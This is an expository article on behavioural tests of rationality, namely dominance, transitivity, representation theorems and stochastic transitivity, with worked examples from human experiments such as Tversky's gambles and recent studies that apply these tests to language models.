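# Behavioural tests of rationality: dominance, transitivity, revealed preference, Dutch books and calibration

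## What a behavioural test of rationality can check

A behavioural test of rationality checks an agent's choices or stated probabilities without examining its inner workings. The agent may be a person, a household, a firm or a computer program. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea fails the test of transitivity, and an observer needs only those three choices to see it. Economists, philosophers and statisticians developed the main tests during the twentieth century, mostly with people in mind. Researchers now run the same tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people have begun to let them make decisions about money.

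Suppose a bank specifies that an AI agent for managing small investment portfolios must be "rational". People use that word for several different requirements, so whoever evaluates the candidates must say which observations would count as failure.

### Three demands in one word

The bank may want the agent to be coherent, so that its choices and probabilities fit together. It may want the agent to be accurate, so that its beliefs match the world. Or it may want the agent to have good aims, which here would mean serving the client. An agent can easily have some of these properties without the others. An agent that expects a market crash every month, and moves all the money into gold each time, may be perfectly coherent but badly wrong. An agent that makes excellent forecasts and consistently uses them to enrich the bank at the client's expense is coherent and accurate but has bad aims.

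Philosophers draw a similar line between structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, and substantive rationality, which is responding properly to reasons and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that holding both is irrational. Coherence appeals to evaluators because they can find a fault without first settling what is true or good. Some philosophers, including John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone, while most epistemologists hold that a person who ignores her evidence is irrational however coherent her beliefs are. The bank's evaluator does not need to settle this dispute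 as long as she says which demand she is testing.

Coherence is a relation among an agent's choices and probabilities, so a record of them is enough to reveal incoherence. Checking accuracy also requires a record of what happened. Choices are evidence of an agent's aims, but no pattern of choices settles whether those aims are worth pursuing, so judging them requires an outside standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes its subject as "a minimal account of rationality", which leaves aside appropriate desires and reasonable beliefs.

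A high exam score doesn't show that a model's choices are coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) argues that a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. A factual question can be graded against a correct answer, but a choice between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one can't, because it depends on how much risk the client will bear.

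### What goes into a test

The tests use three kinds of data: choices between options, divisions of a budget, and stated probabilities. Choices are the simplest. Buchanan and Foster, for example, offered models one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Budget divisions give more information. The agent receives an income and a list of prices and chooses how much of each good to buy, and the evaluator repeats the question with different prices. Each answer ranks the chosen bundle above everything else the agent could have afforded. For stated probabilities, an evaluator might ask for the chance of rain tomorrow in Boston and the chance of rain tomorrow in Boston or New York. The second should be at least as high as the first.

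To say what coherent choices are, theorists begin with a *preference relation*, the ranking of options that an observer attributes to an agent, written "x is at least as good as y". If x is at least as good as y and not the reverse, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. Two conditions do most of the work:

- *Completeness*: the agent ranks any two options one way, ranks them the other way, or ties them.
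- *Transitivity*: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Completeness is contentious, partly because people disagree about what a preference is. Many economists equate preference with choice, which guarantees completeness, since the agent always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a reasonable person may have no judgement about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

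A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1, because only the order carries information. To learn how far apart the cities stand, offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. Say this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Put Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0. The lottery's *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, is then

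3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4,

so Bangkok gets 3/4 too. The end points are arbitrary (5 and 1 would put Bangkok at 4), but Bangkok's relative position between them is not. And the number has consequences. If the traveller maximises expected utility, she must take a 90% chance of Cardiff over the sure trip to Bangkok and must turn down a 50% chance. Should she do otherwise while her ranking and her point of indifference stay put, no utilities for the three cities will account for all her answers.

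### What a representation theorem proves

A *representation theorem* shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective describes it. In the simplest case, where the set of options is finite, a utility function can represent a preference relation exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

If a utility function represents a ranking, the ranking must be complete and transitive, because the order of numbers is. Conversely, if a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, each option can be scored by counting the options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity makes x at least as good as everything y is at least as good as, so x scores no lower than y. If x is strictly better than y, x scores higher, because x's count includes x and y's count does not. The scores are therefore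 a utility function for the ranking.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries in 1944. An agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions. Under *continuity*, an option ranked between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some lottery over those two. Under *independence*, mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion never reverses their order.

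The "only if" half is what makes a failed test informative. Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. The evaluator can therefore rule out every utility function over those options without guessing what the agent wants.

The "if" half of such a theorem matters when a system passes the test. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such theorems to evaluate and train AI systems, and stresses that after a pass, no other test of the same answers, by the same standard of rationality, could find a fault. A checklist of known biases doesn't guarantee this. The classical theorems assume preferences over a vast range of options, while an evaluator has perhaps a few hundred answers, so Andrews turns to theorems that apply to finite records, such as Afriat's for choices under a budget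 and de Finetti's for stated probabilities.

Passing a behavioural test shows only that at least one objective fits the answers collected. Usually many do, and Andrews notes that the beliefs and utilities in question could be terrible. A pass doesn't show that the agent stores or consults any of these objectives. A program that picks whichever available option comes first on a fixed list will pass the ordinal test perfectly, even though it contains no utilities. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue more generally that representation theorems can neither characterise an agent's degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

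A utility function that fits a model's past choices may also fail to predict new ones. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that a utility function fits large language models' choices between statements, and fits better as the models grow. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements from that work and wrote seven versions of each, running from weakest to strongest in whatever made the statement worth choosing. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements, running 20 trials per pair. A stronger version should win at least as often as a weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preserved the full seven-step order in 41.3% of comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6% with reasoning on. A single trial going the other way can break the order, so these figures may make the model look more erratic than it is. They are still a good reason not to assume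 that a fitted utility function will predict what the model chooses next.

These coherence tests don't need an answer key. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, the probabilities are inconsistent whether or not it rains. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies (of the events given 70%, about 70% happen), so the evaluator needs outcomes to check it. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of none every day in the desert is coherent but badly calibrated. Andrews observes that a model can also be well calibrated on many events while its probabilities contradict one another. Coherence tests are convenient for AI systems because a program can generate thousands of artificial choice problems and score the replies without human labels.

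### Getting choices and probabilities out of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster apply this by ending each question with "I choose Option" and looking only at the next token. If A's logit exceeds B's by 1 at temperature 1, the model picks A in about 73% of the cases where it picks either. For seven models with public weights, they read the logits directly. For five commercial models, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted the answers, or used first-token probabilities where the provider made them available. Counting is less precise, since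 the observed share has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 independent draws from a model that is equally likely to pick either option.

None of these twelve models reasons before answering, and a one-token answer leaves no room to work anything out. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and found higher compliance when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements. Buchanan and Foster's results fit poorly with that conclusion, since their models scored at or near the ceiling on continuity and, with one exception, on transitivity. The tasks probably explain much of the gap, because a portfolio question requires comparing one pair of numbers with another, whereas some of Tak and colleagues' questions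 left the goal open to interpretation. The bank's evaluator would do best to test the agent in the mode it will work in.

A tester can get a model's probabilities by asking it to state a number, reading them off the logits, or collecting many answers and counting. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a study of how models spread probability over travel destinations, used stated numbers because the alternatives were infeasible at its scale, though it cites an argument by Hu and Levy that direct readings are more faithful. These methods may disagree, so a model's stated numbers could be coherent even if the answers it gives are not.

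The answer format probably also accounts for some of the tidy rankings in this literature. Most experiments force a choice between A and B, so the data satisfy completeness automatically. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models also reply "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of replies were neutral in this way. It then compared each model's abstract ranking of values with the ranking implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, allowing neutral replies to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas too pushed the correlation to zero or below for many models, because so few decisive choices remained.

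### Why variable answers complicate every test

The axioms describe an agent with one fixed ranking, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, partly for reasons unrelated to the options. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by asking each question twice, with the labels swapped, and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit of whichever portfolio is labelled A, and favours portfolio X by 1. The gap of A over B is 3 when X is labelled A and 1 when X is labelled B. Half the difference is 1, the model's preference for X without the effect of the label.

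Even after corrections of this kind, an agent's choices may not fit a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to choose between every pair from four sets of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. They tested whether the answers fit a *single noisy ranking*, meaning one fixed ranking followed with random errors, and rejected it in nearly every case. It still failed when they held wording and order fixed. A *mixture of rankings*, in which each choice follows one of several transitive rankings drawn at random, often predicted the answers better.

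Majority answers can mislead an evaluator when an agent mixes several rankings. Suppose an agent follows the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B with equal probability. It then chooses A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Its majority answers are intransitive, although every ranking behind them is transitive. Majority answers can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that answers almost at random, with a slight lean towards one ranking, will pass a transitivity test on its majority answers, while a user who sees one reply at a time will constantly meet contradictions.

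Tests of budget choices and stated probabilities have the same problem. If a model gives rain a 70% chance on one call and no rain a 32% chance on the next, its probabilities sum to 102% and it fails an exact test, though the gap hardly matters. Given enough questions, almost any agent whose answers vary will fail an exact test somewhere. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance how many samples to take, whether to score single replies or averages, and how large a violation must be before it counts, and different decisions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

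## Dominance: choosing what is worse in every case

An option is *dominated* if some available alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. An agent fails the dominance test by choosing a dominated option. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, called dominance "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice". It is also easy to test, because a single choice can reveal a failure and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the agent trades risk against return. But most people fail the test when the options are presented in a way that obscures which is worse.

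### Comparing states and comparing chances

*Statewise dominance* compares two options state by state, where a state is a way the world might turn out. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the colour of a marble drawn from a box decides what each lottery pays:

| Colour | Chance | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Red | 6% | win $45 | win $45 |
| Green | 1% | win $30 | win $45 |
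| Blue | 1% | lose $15 | lose $10 |
| Yellow | 2% | lose $15 | lose $15 |

B never pays less than A, and it pays more on green and on blue. A is therefore dominated.

*First-order stochastic dominance* ignores the states and compares only the chances of reaching each amount of money. Write F(t) for the probability that a lottery pays t or less, its cumulative distribution. B stochastically dominates A if F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every amount t, with a strict inequality for at least one. To check this, list every possible amount in order and add up the probabilities from the top, as *A Random Rule Model* (2026) does in its definition:

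| Chance of ending with at least | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| +$45 | 6% | 7% |
| +$30 | 7% | 7% |
| $0 | 97% | 97% |
| −$10 | 97% | 98% |
| −$15 | 100% | 100% |

B's figure is at least as high in every row and higher in two, so B dominates A in this sense too. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a bet that pays $11 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates a bet that pays $10 if the same coin lands heads, yet the $10 bet pays more when the coin lands heads.

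Stochastic dominance matters because it settles the choice for every agent that maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less. To compute a lottery's expected utility, start from the utility of the worst amount, then add each step up in utility multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far. For the two marble lotteries, all but two of the terms cancel:

EU(B) − EU(A) = 0.01 × [u(45) − u(30)] + 0.01 × [u(−10) − u(−15)]

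Both brackets are positive whether the agent is cautious or reckless, so no attitude to risk can justify choosing A. The same idea applies to a sequence of trades that leaves an agent worse off than not trading, and to a forecast that scores worse than some other forecast whatever happens.

### Why people choose dominated lotteries

All 88 people to whom Tversky and Kahneman offered lotteries A and B chose B. Then they disguised the problem by merging colours that paid the same amount:

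| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Lottery D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

C gives the same chance of each amount as A, and D the same as B. This time 58% of 124 people chose the dominated lottery, C, although they knew that one in ten of them would play for real money. C is worth only 20 cents less than D on average. It may have tempted people because it has two winning colours and one losing colour, while D has one winning colour and two losing ones. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that people give small probabilities too much weight, so that separate 6% and 1% chances of winning count for more than a single 7% chance.

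Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, pointed out that 58% of 124 people is not significantly more than half. On that evidence alone, people might have been guessing once they could no longer see which gamble was better. They used a method that makes people prefer the worse gamble much more reliably. They started with a gamble that pays $12 with a 10% chance and $96 with a 90% chance. To improve it, they split the 10% chance of $12 in half and raised one half to $14. To worsen the original, they split the 90% chance of $96 and lowered a small part of it to $90.

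| | Low prizes | High prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Improved gamble | 5%: $12; 5%: $14 | 90%: $96 |
| Worsened gamble | 10%: $12 | 5%: $90; 85%: $96 |

The improved gamble beats the original, which beats the worsened one. But 73 of 100 undergraduates chose the worsened gamble. Birnbaum and Navarrete included four pairs of this kind among more than a hundred other choices, and participants violated dominance 70% of the time across the four. Random guessing can't explain this, because it would have led about six people to choose the worse gamble all four times, and 41 did. On average, participants offered $7.98 to have the worse gamble instead of the better one. The same people chose the worse gamble only 4% of the time when the dominance was obvious, such as when two gambles differed in a single prize.

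The recipe also helps to explain why people choose the worse gamble. Suppose an agent has transitive preferences, likes a gamble more when one of its prizes rises, and treats two branches with the same prize as one branch. It then prefers the improved gamble to the original and the original to the worsened one, so it chooses the improved gamble over the worsened one. Anyone who reliably chooses the worsened gamble breaks at least one of these three conditions. Birnbaum and Navarrete think people break the third, because splitting a gamble's good outcome into two branches makes the gamble more attractive to them. Their case is fairly strong, because a model with this feature, fitted to earlier data, had predicted the violations before they ran the experiment.

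Bruner (2008) objected that such laboratory evidence relies on hypothetical questions, which give people little reason to report their true preferences. The objection applies less to the marble lotteries, where some participants played for money, and less still to choices of health insurance. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 deductible (the amount the patient pays before the insurer starts to pay), while the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more per year. The lower deductible can save at most $500, so anyone who picks it ends the year at least $100 poorer, sick or well. Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor reported in 2017 that 23,894 employees of one American firm chose from a menu on which nearly every low-deductible plan was dominated in this way. Most of them picked a dominated plan, at an extra cost equal to about 24% of their premiums.

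Other firms offer similar choices. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) compared high-deductible and low-deductible plans at employers that offered both. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year.

Dominance failures may matter more than violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which has been the focus of much of the criticism of expected utility since the 1950s. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together for each person. For the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small relative to departures from completeness, transitivity or stochastic dominance. Because this comparison groups several conditions together, it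 doesn't show how much of the departure from expected utility comes from dominance alone.

### When each choice passes and the pair fails

Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make a choice in each:

- *Gains*: a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000 and otherwise nothing.
- *Losses*: a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 and otherwise nothing.

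In the first decision, 84% took the sure $240, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Neither choice looks foolish. Taking the $240 means giving up $10 on average for certainty, as cautious people often do. In the second decision, both options lose the same amount on average, so anyone who hopes to lose nothing may gamble.

Someone who takes the sure gain and the risky loss has a combined 25% chance of ending $240 up and a 75% chance of ending $760 down ($240 minus $1,000). The two rejected options together offered a 25% chance of ending $250 up ($1,000 minus $750) and a 75% chance of ending $750 down.

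| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The popular pair is $10 worse in both columns, yet 73% of people chose it and only 3% chose the pair that dominates it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures, everyone chose the better pair. This is stochastic dominance, not statewise dominance, because the two gambles depend on separate draws. If one draw fails to win the $1,000 and the other avoids the $1,000 loss, the popular pair leaves a person better off.

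An evaluator who scored the two decisions separately would find nothing wrong. A single utility function, defined on the gain or loss in each decision, can fit both choices. The fault appears only when the evaluator adds the payoffs, which assumes that the person cares about the total. Economists call the habit of judging decisions one at a time *narrow bracketing*. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of models, an agent satisfies dominance over its total income only if it evaluates all its sources of income together. Evaluating some of them together helps, but any division that affects the agent's choices can still lead it to choose a dominated combination.

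An agent that ranks gambles by their average payoff alone can safely decide them separately, because averages add up. It would never end up with the popular pair, which loses $510 on average, because the rejected pair loses $500. A cautious agent doesn't have this protection. This matters to the bank that wants a rational AI agent to manage portfolios. If the agent handles each trade in a fresh session and can't see the client's other holdings, every trade could pass the dominance test even if the whole portfolio would fail it. The evaluator should therefore also test the combined result of several decisions.

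### What the evaluator has to know

To call an option dominated, the evaluator must know what the agent counts as better. With lotteries over money, it is usually safe to assume that more is better, but real choices are harder to judge. An employee with no savings might sensibly prefer a higher premium, spread over twelve months, to a $1,000 bill in a single week, because she cares about when she pays as well as how much. A plan that costs more in total is then not necessarily dominated for her.

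The evaluator must also be sure that the agent's act does not affect which state obtains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, gives the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out her options in a table like this one, to which I have no need to add anything but illustrative utilities:

| | Pass | Fail |
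|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 0 |
| Don't study | 11 | 1 |

Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and a free evening at 1. Whether she passes or fails, she is better off by 1 if she has not studied, so she concludes that studying is a waste of effort. Her mistake is to treat the result as fixed, when studying makes her more likely to pass. If she has an 80% chance of passing with study and a 30% chance without, studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and not studying has 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4, so she should study.

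Everyone agrees about the student, but philosophers disagree about cases where an act is evidence about the state without causing it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as follows. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if the predictor has forecast that the agent will take both.

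| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Causal decision theorists hold that dominance reasoning applies, because the forecast is already made and the agent can't change it. If p is the probability that the million is in the box, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

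Evidential decision theorists instead use the probability of each forecast given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect $990,000, and an agent that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. On this view, the columns are not independent of the act, so the two-boxer makes the same kind of mistake as the student.

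The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that even someone who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also grant that, before the predictor makes the forecast, it is rational to become disposed to take one box, while insisting that the act of taking one box is irrational.

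The same dispute arises without an imaginary predictor in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two isolated players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the players think alike and know it, each player's choice is evidence of the other's, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether to cooperate. Two copies of the same language model could be in this position, and an evaluator who marks cooperation between them as a dominance failure has sided with the causal theorists. Tests that use marbles, dice or coins avoid the problem because the agent's choice neither affects the outcome nor provides evidence about it.

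### Dominance tests on language models

Researchers have tested language models on rationality item by item for several years. In 2024, Narun Raman and colleagues published STEER, a benchmark that Andrews describes as breaking rationality into separate elements and producing a report card for each model. The models of that time are now old, and newer studies test dominance more directly.

Buchanan and Foster's 2026 study of portfolio choices included a dominance test, which they call monotonicity. One portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation than the other. All twelve models got a perfect score of 1.000. This result is weaker than it looks, partly because of the scoring. A model passes a comparison if it gives the better portfolio a higher probability than the worse one, after correction for the order of the labels, so a model that picked the worse portfolio 49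 times in 100 would still pass.

A higher average return with a lower standard deviation also does not guarantee stochastic dominance. Suppose one portfolio returns either −4% or 16% and another returns either −15% or 25%, with equal chances in each case. The first has the higher average (6% against 5%) and the lower standard deviation (10% against 20%), but only the second can return 25%, so a risk-seeking agent could rationally choose it, as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge. Their result is good evidence that the models favour higher returns and lower risk, but we can infer little from it about how they would handle a gamble like Birnbaum and Navarrete's, because the better portfolio was better on both of the numbers the model was shown.

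The models' preferences between two portfolios also shifted when Buchanan and Foster added a third that was worse than both. On their index, 1 means that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other stayed the same. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for a small Llama model down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.920 corresponds to odds that change by about 17%, and a score of 0.122 to odds that change about fifteenfold. The models mostly still ranked the original two portfolios in the same order, so the effect on actual choices was largest where the model was close to indifferent.

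Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, designed a choice that could lead models to pick options that are in effect dominated, though they do not describe them that way. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, two models from 2024, about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that trade one for one. The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a safe payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. The lottery is always worth 10 units, so a safe payment of 8 or 5 is worse whichever currency the lottery pays.

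Before the choice, the models read that people preferred one of the currencies, for instance that they would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas. Both models became more willing to take the safe payment when it came in the favoured currency. This effect weakened as the payment shrank, most clearly at 5 units, so the models did respond to how much they were giving up. A belief that Tenits were worth more would justify taking 5 units only if a model valued a Tana at less than half a Tenit, and nothing it had read suggested a gap that large. The same bias appeared in a second study, where the models read only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal.

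These experiments give the bank's evaluator good reason to test more than transparent comparisons. A program can generate any number of split-branch gambles and paired decisions, and check each for stochastic dominance by adding up probabilities from the highest payoff down. The evaluator can then give the agent the same problem in a plain form and a disguised one. An agent that fails only the disguised form has the weakness Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Combining equal outcomes and adding up payoffs before choosing may be enough to correct it.

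## Transitivity: choices that run in a circle

An agent that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has made choices that no ranking can explain. Unlike a dominance test, a transitivity test doesn't require the evaluator to know what the agent counts as better, so it works as well for jokes and moral dilemmas as for lotteries. But most agents sometimes answer the same question differently, which makes it hard to say which choices to check for a cycle. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and researchers who test language models face the same problem.

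### Checking every triple

The evaluator offers the agent every pair from a set of options, then examines the options three at a time. If the agent must choose one option from each pair, the three pairs in a triple allow eight patterns of answers. Six match a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. An agent that flips a coin for every answer therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

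Longer cycles need no separate check, because each contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

A set of n options contains n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the number grows roughly with the cube of n:

| Options | Pairs | Triples | Chance that coin flips produce no cycle |
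|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 12% |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.24% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | practically zero |

With seven options, an agent will hardly ever pass by luck, but a single unfortunate answer can make it fail. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows why the number of cycles is a poor measure of how irrational the agent is. Suppose options are numbered from 0 to 101, and an agent always picks the higher number except in one pair. It has one three-option cycle if it picks 0 over 2, but a hundred if it picks 0 over 101. In both cases, changing one answer would restore a perfect ranking.

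### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Amos Tversky reported an experiment designed to produce cycles. He used five gambles, each with some chance of a prize and otherwise nothing. From one gamble to the next, the prize fell slightly and the chance of winning rose slightly. When Regenwetter and his co-authors repeated the experiment, they converted the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
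|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

Tversky thought some people follow a rule called a *lexicographic semiorder*. They pick the gamble with the larger prize unless the other gamble clearly has a better chance of winning. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in their chance of winning, which is hard to see on the spinner-like wheels that displayed the odds. Someone who follows the rule therefore picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference between 7/24 and 11/24 is easy to see, so the same person picks e over a.

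Tversky screened 18 volunteers, kept the eight who seemed most prone to such choices, and offered them each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if the person chose it more often than not. Some participants' majority choices ran in a circle, and he concluded that people can have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and his co-authors found more than 600 citations of the result in 20 years.

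### Three conditions for variable answers

Counting majorities turns variable answers into a fixed set of preferences, but it treats a person who picks x over y 11 times in 20 the same as one who always picks x. It also produces cycles by chance. Someone who is indifferent among three options, and chooses at random 21 times per pair, will show a majority cycle a quarter of the time.

To do better, a tester has to say what transitivity implies for probabilities. Write P(x,y) for the probability that the agent chooses x over y. Three conditions are common:

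- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) is at least 1/2.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of the two.
- The *triangle inequality*: P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The weak condition corresponds to the loosest kind of noisy ranking, in which the agent follows a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. The strong condition follows from a more specific kind, in which each option has a fixed score and the agent adds an independent random error to each score, then picks the option with the higher total. If x scores higher than y and y scores higher than z, the gap between x and z is the widest, so the agent should pick x over z most reliably.

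Breaking the strong condition is not always a fault. A traveller may always pick a trip to Paris with a free coffee over the same trip without one, yet be torn between the plain Paris trip and a trip to Rome. Adding the coffee will hardly change that second choice, so she might pick Paris with coffee over Rome only 51% of the time. This breaks the strong condition, which would require 100% here, but her choices contain no cycle.

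The triangle inequality tests for a mixture of rankings. When every question forces a choice, P(z,x) = 1 − P(x,z), so the condition can take a form that is easier to understand:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2

A ranking can place x above y, y above z or z above x, but it can satisfy at most two of these at once, because all three together make a cycle. If an agent draws a ranking at random for each answer, its three probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 2. The earlier example of three equally likely rankings reaches this limit exactly:

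| Ranking | x over y | y over z | z over x |
|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | yes | yes | no |
| yzx | no | yes | yes |
| zxy | yes | no | yes |
| Share of rankings | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Regenwetter and his co-authors give the example of a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her choices over a term look circular, but on any one day she ranks the places by distance.

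If each of the three probabilities is 0.8 instead, they add up to 2.4. A ranking can add at most 2 to the total, so no mixture of rankings fits. A cyclic set of preferences can add 3, so an agent that draws a whole set of preferences for each answer would have to draw a cyclic set at least 40% of the time.

An agent can also pass the weak condition and fail the triangle inequality. Suppose it picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 70% of the time. Its majority choices follow the ranking xyz, but 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. For up to five options, a mixture of rankings exists whenever every triple satisfies the triangle inequality. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

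### Did Tversky's participants have cycles?

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data. Six of his eight participants violated it somewhere, but only one participant's violation was clearly too large to be sampling error (p = 0.01), and a second was borderline (p = 0.05). Because Tversky had picked these eight for their tendency to cycle, this is weak evidence that people's preferences are intransitive. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already found that only one violation of the weak condition in Tversky's data was statistically significant.

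Regenwetter and colleagues did no screening in their own version of the experiment. Eighteen students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets: Tversky's, one with equal average payoffs, and one with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 data sets, both from the same student, significantly violated the triangle inequality. Chance alone would produce two or three such violations. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected about 77% of data sets simulated from a wide range of probabilities that no mixture fits.

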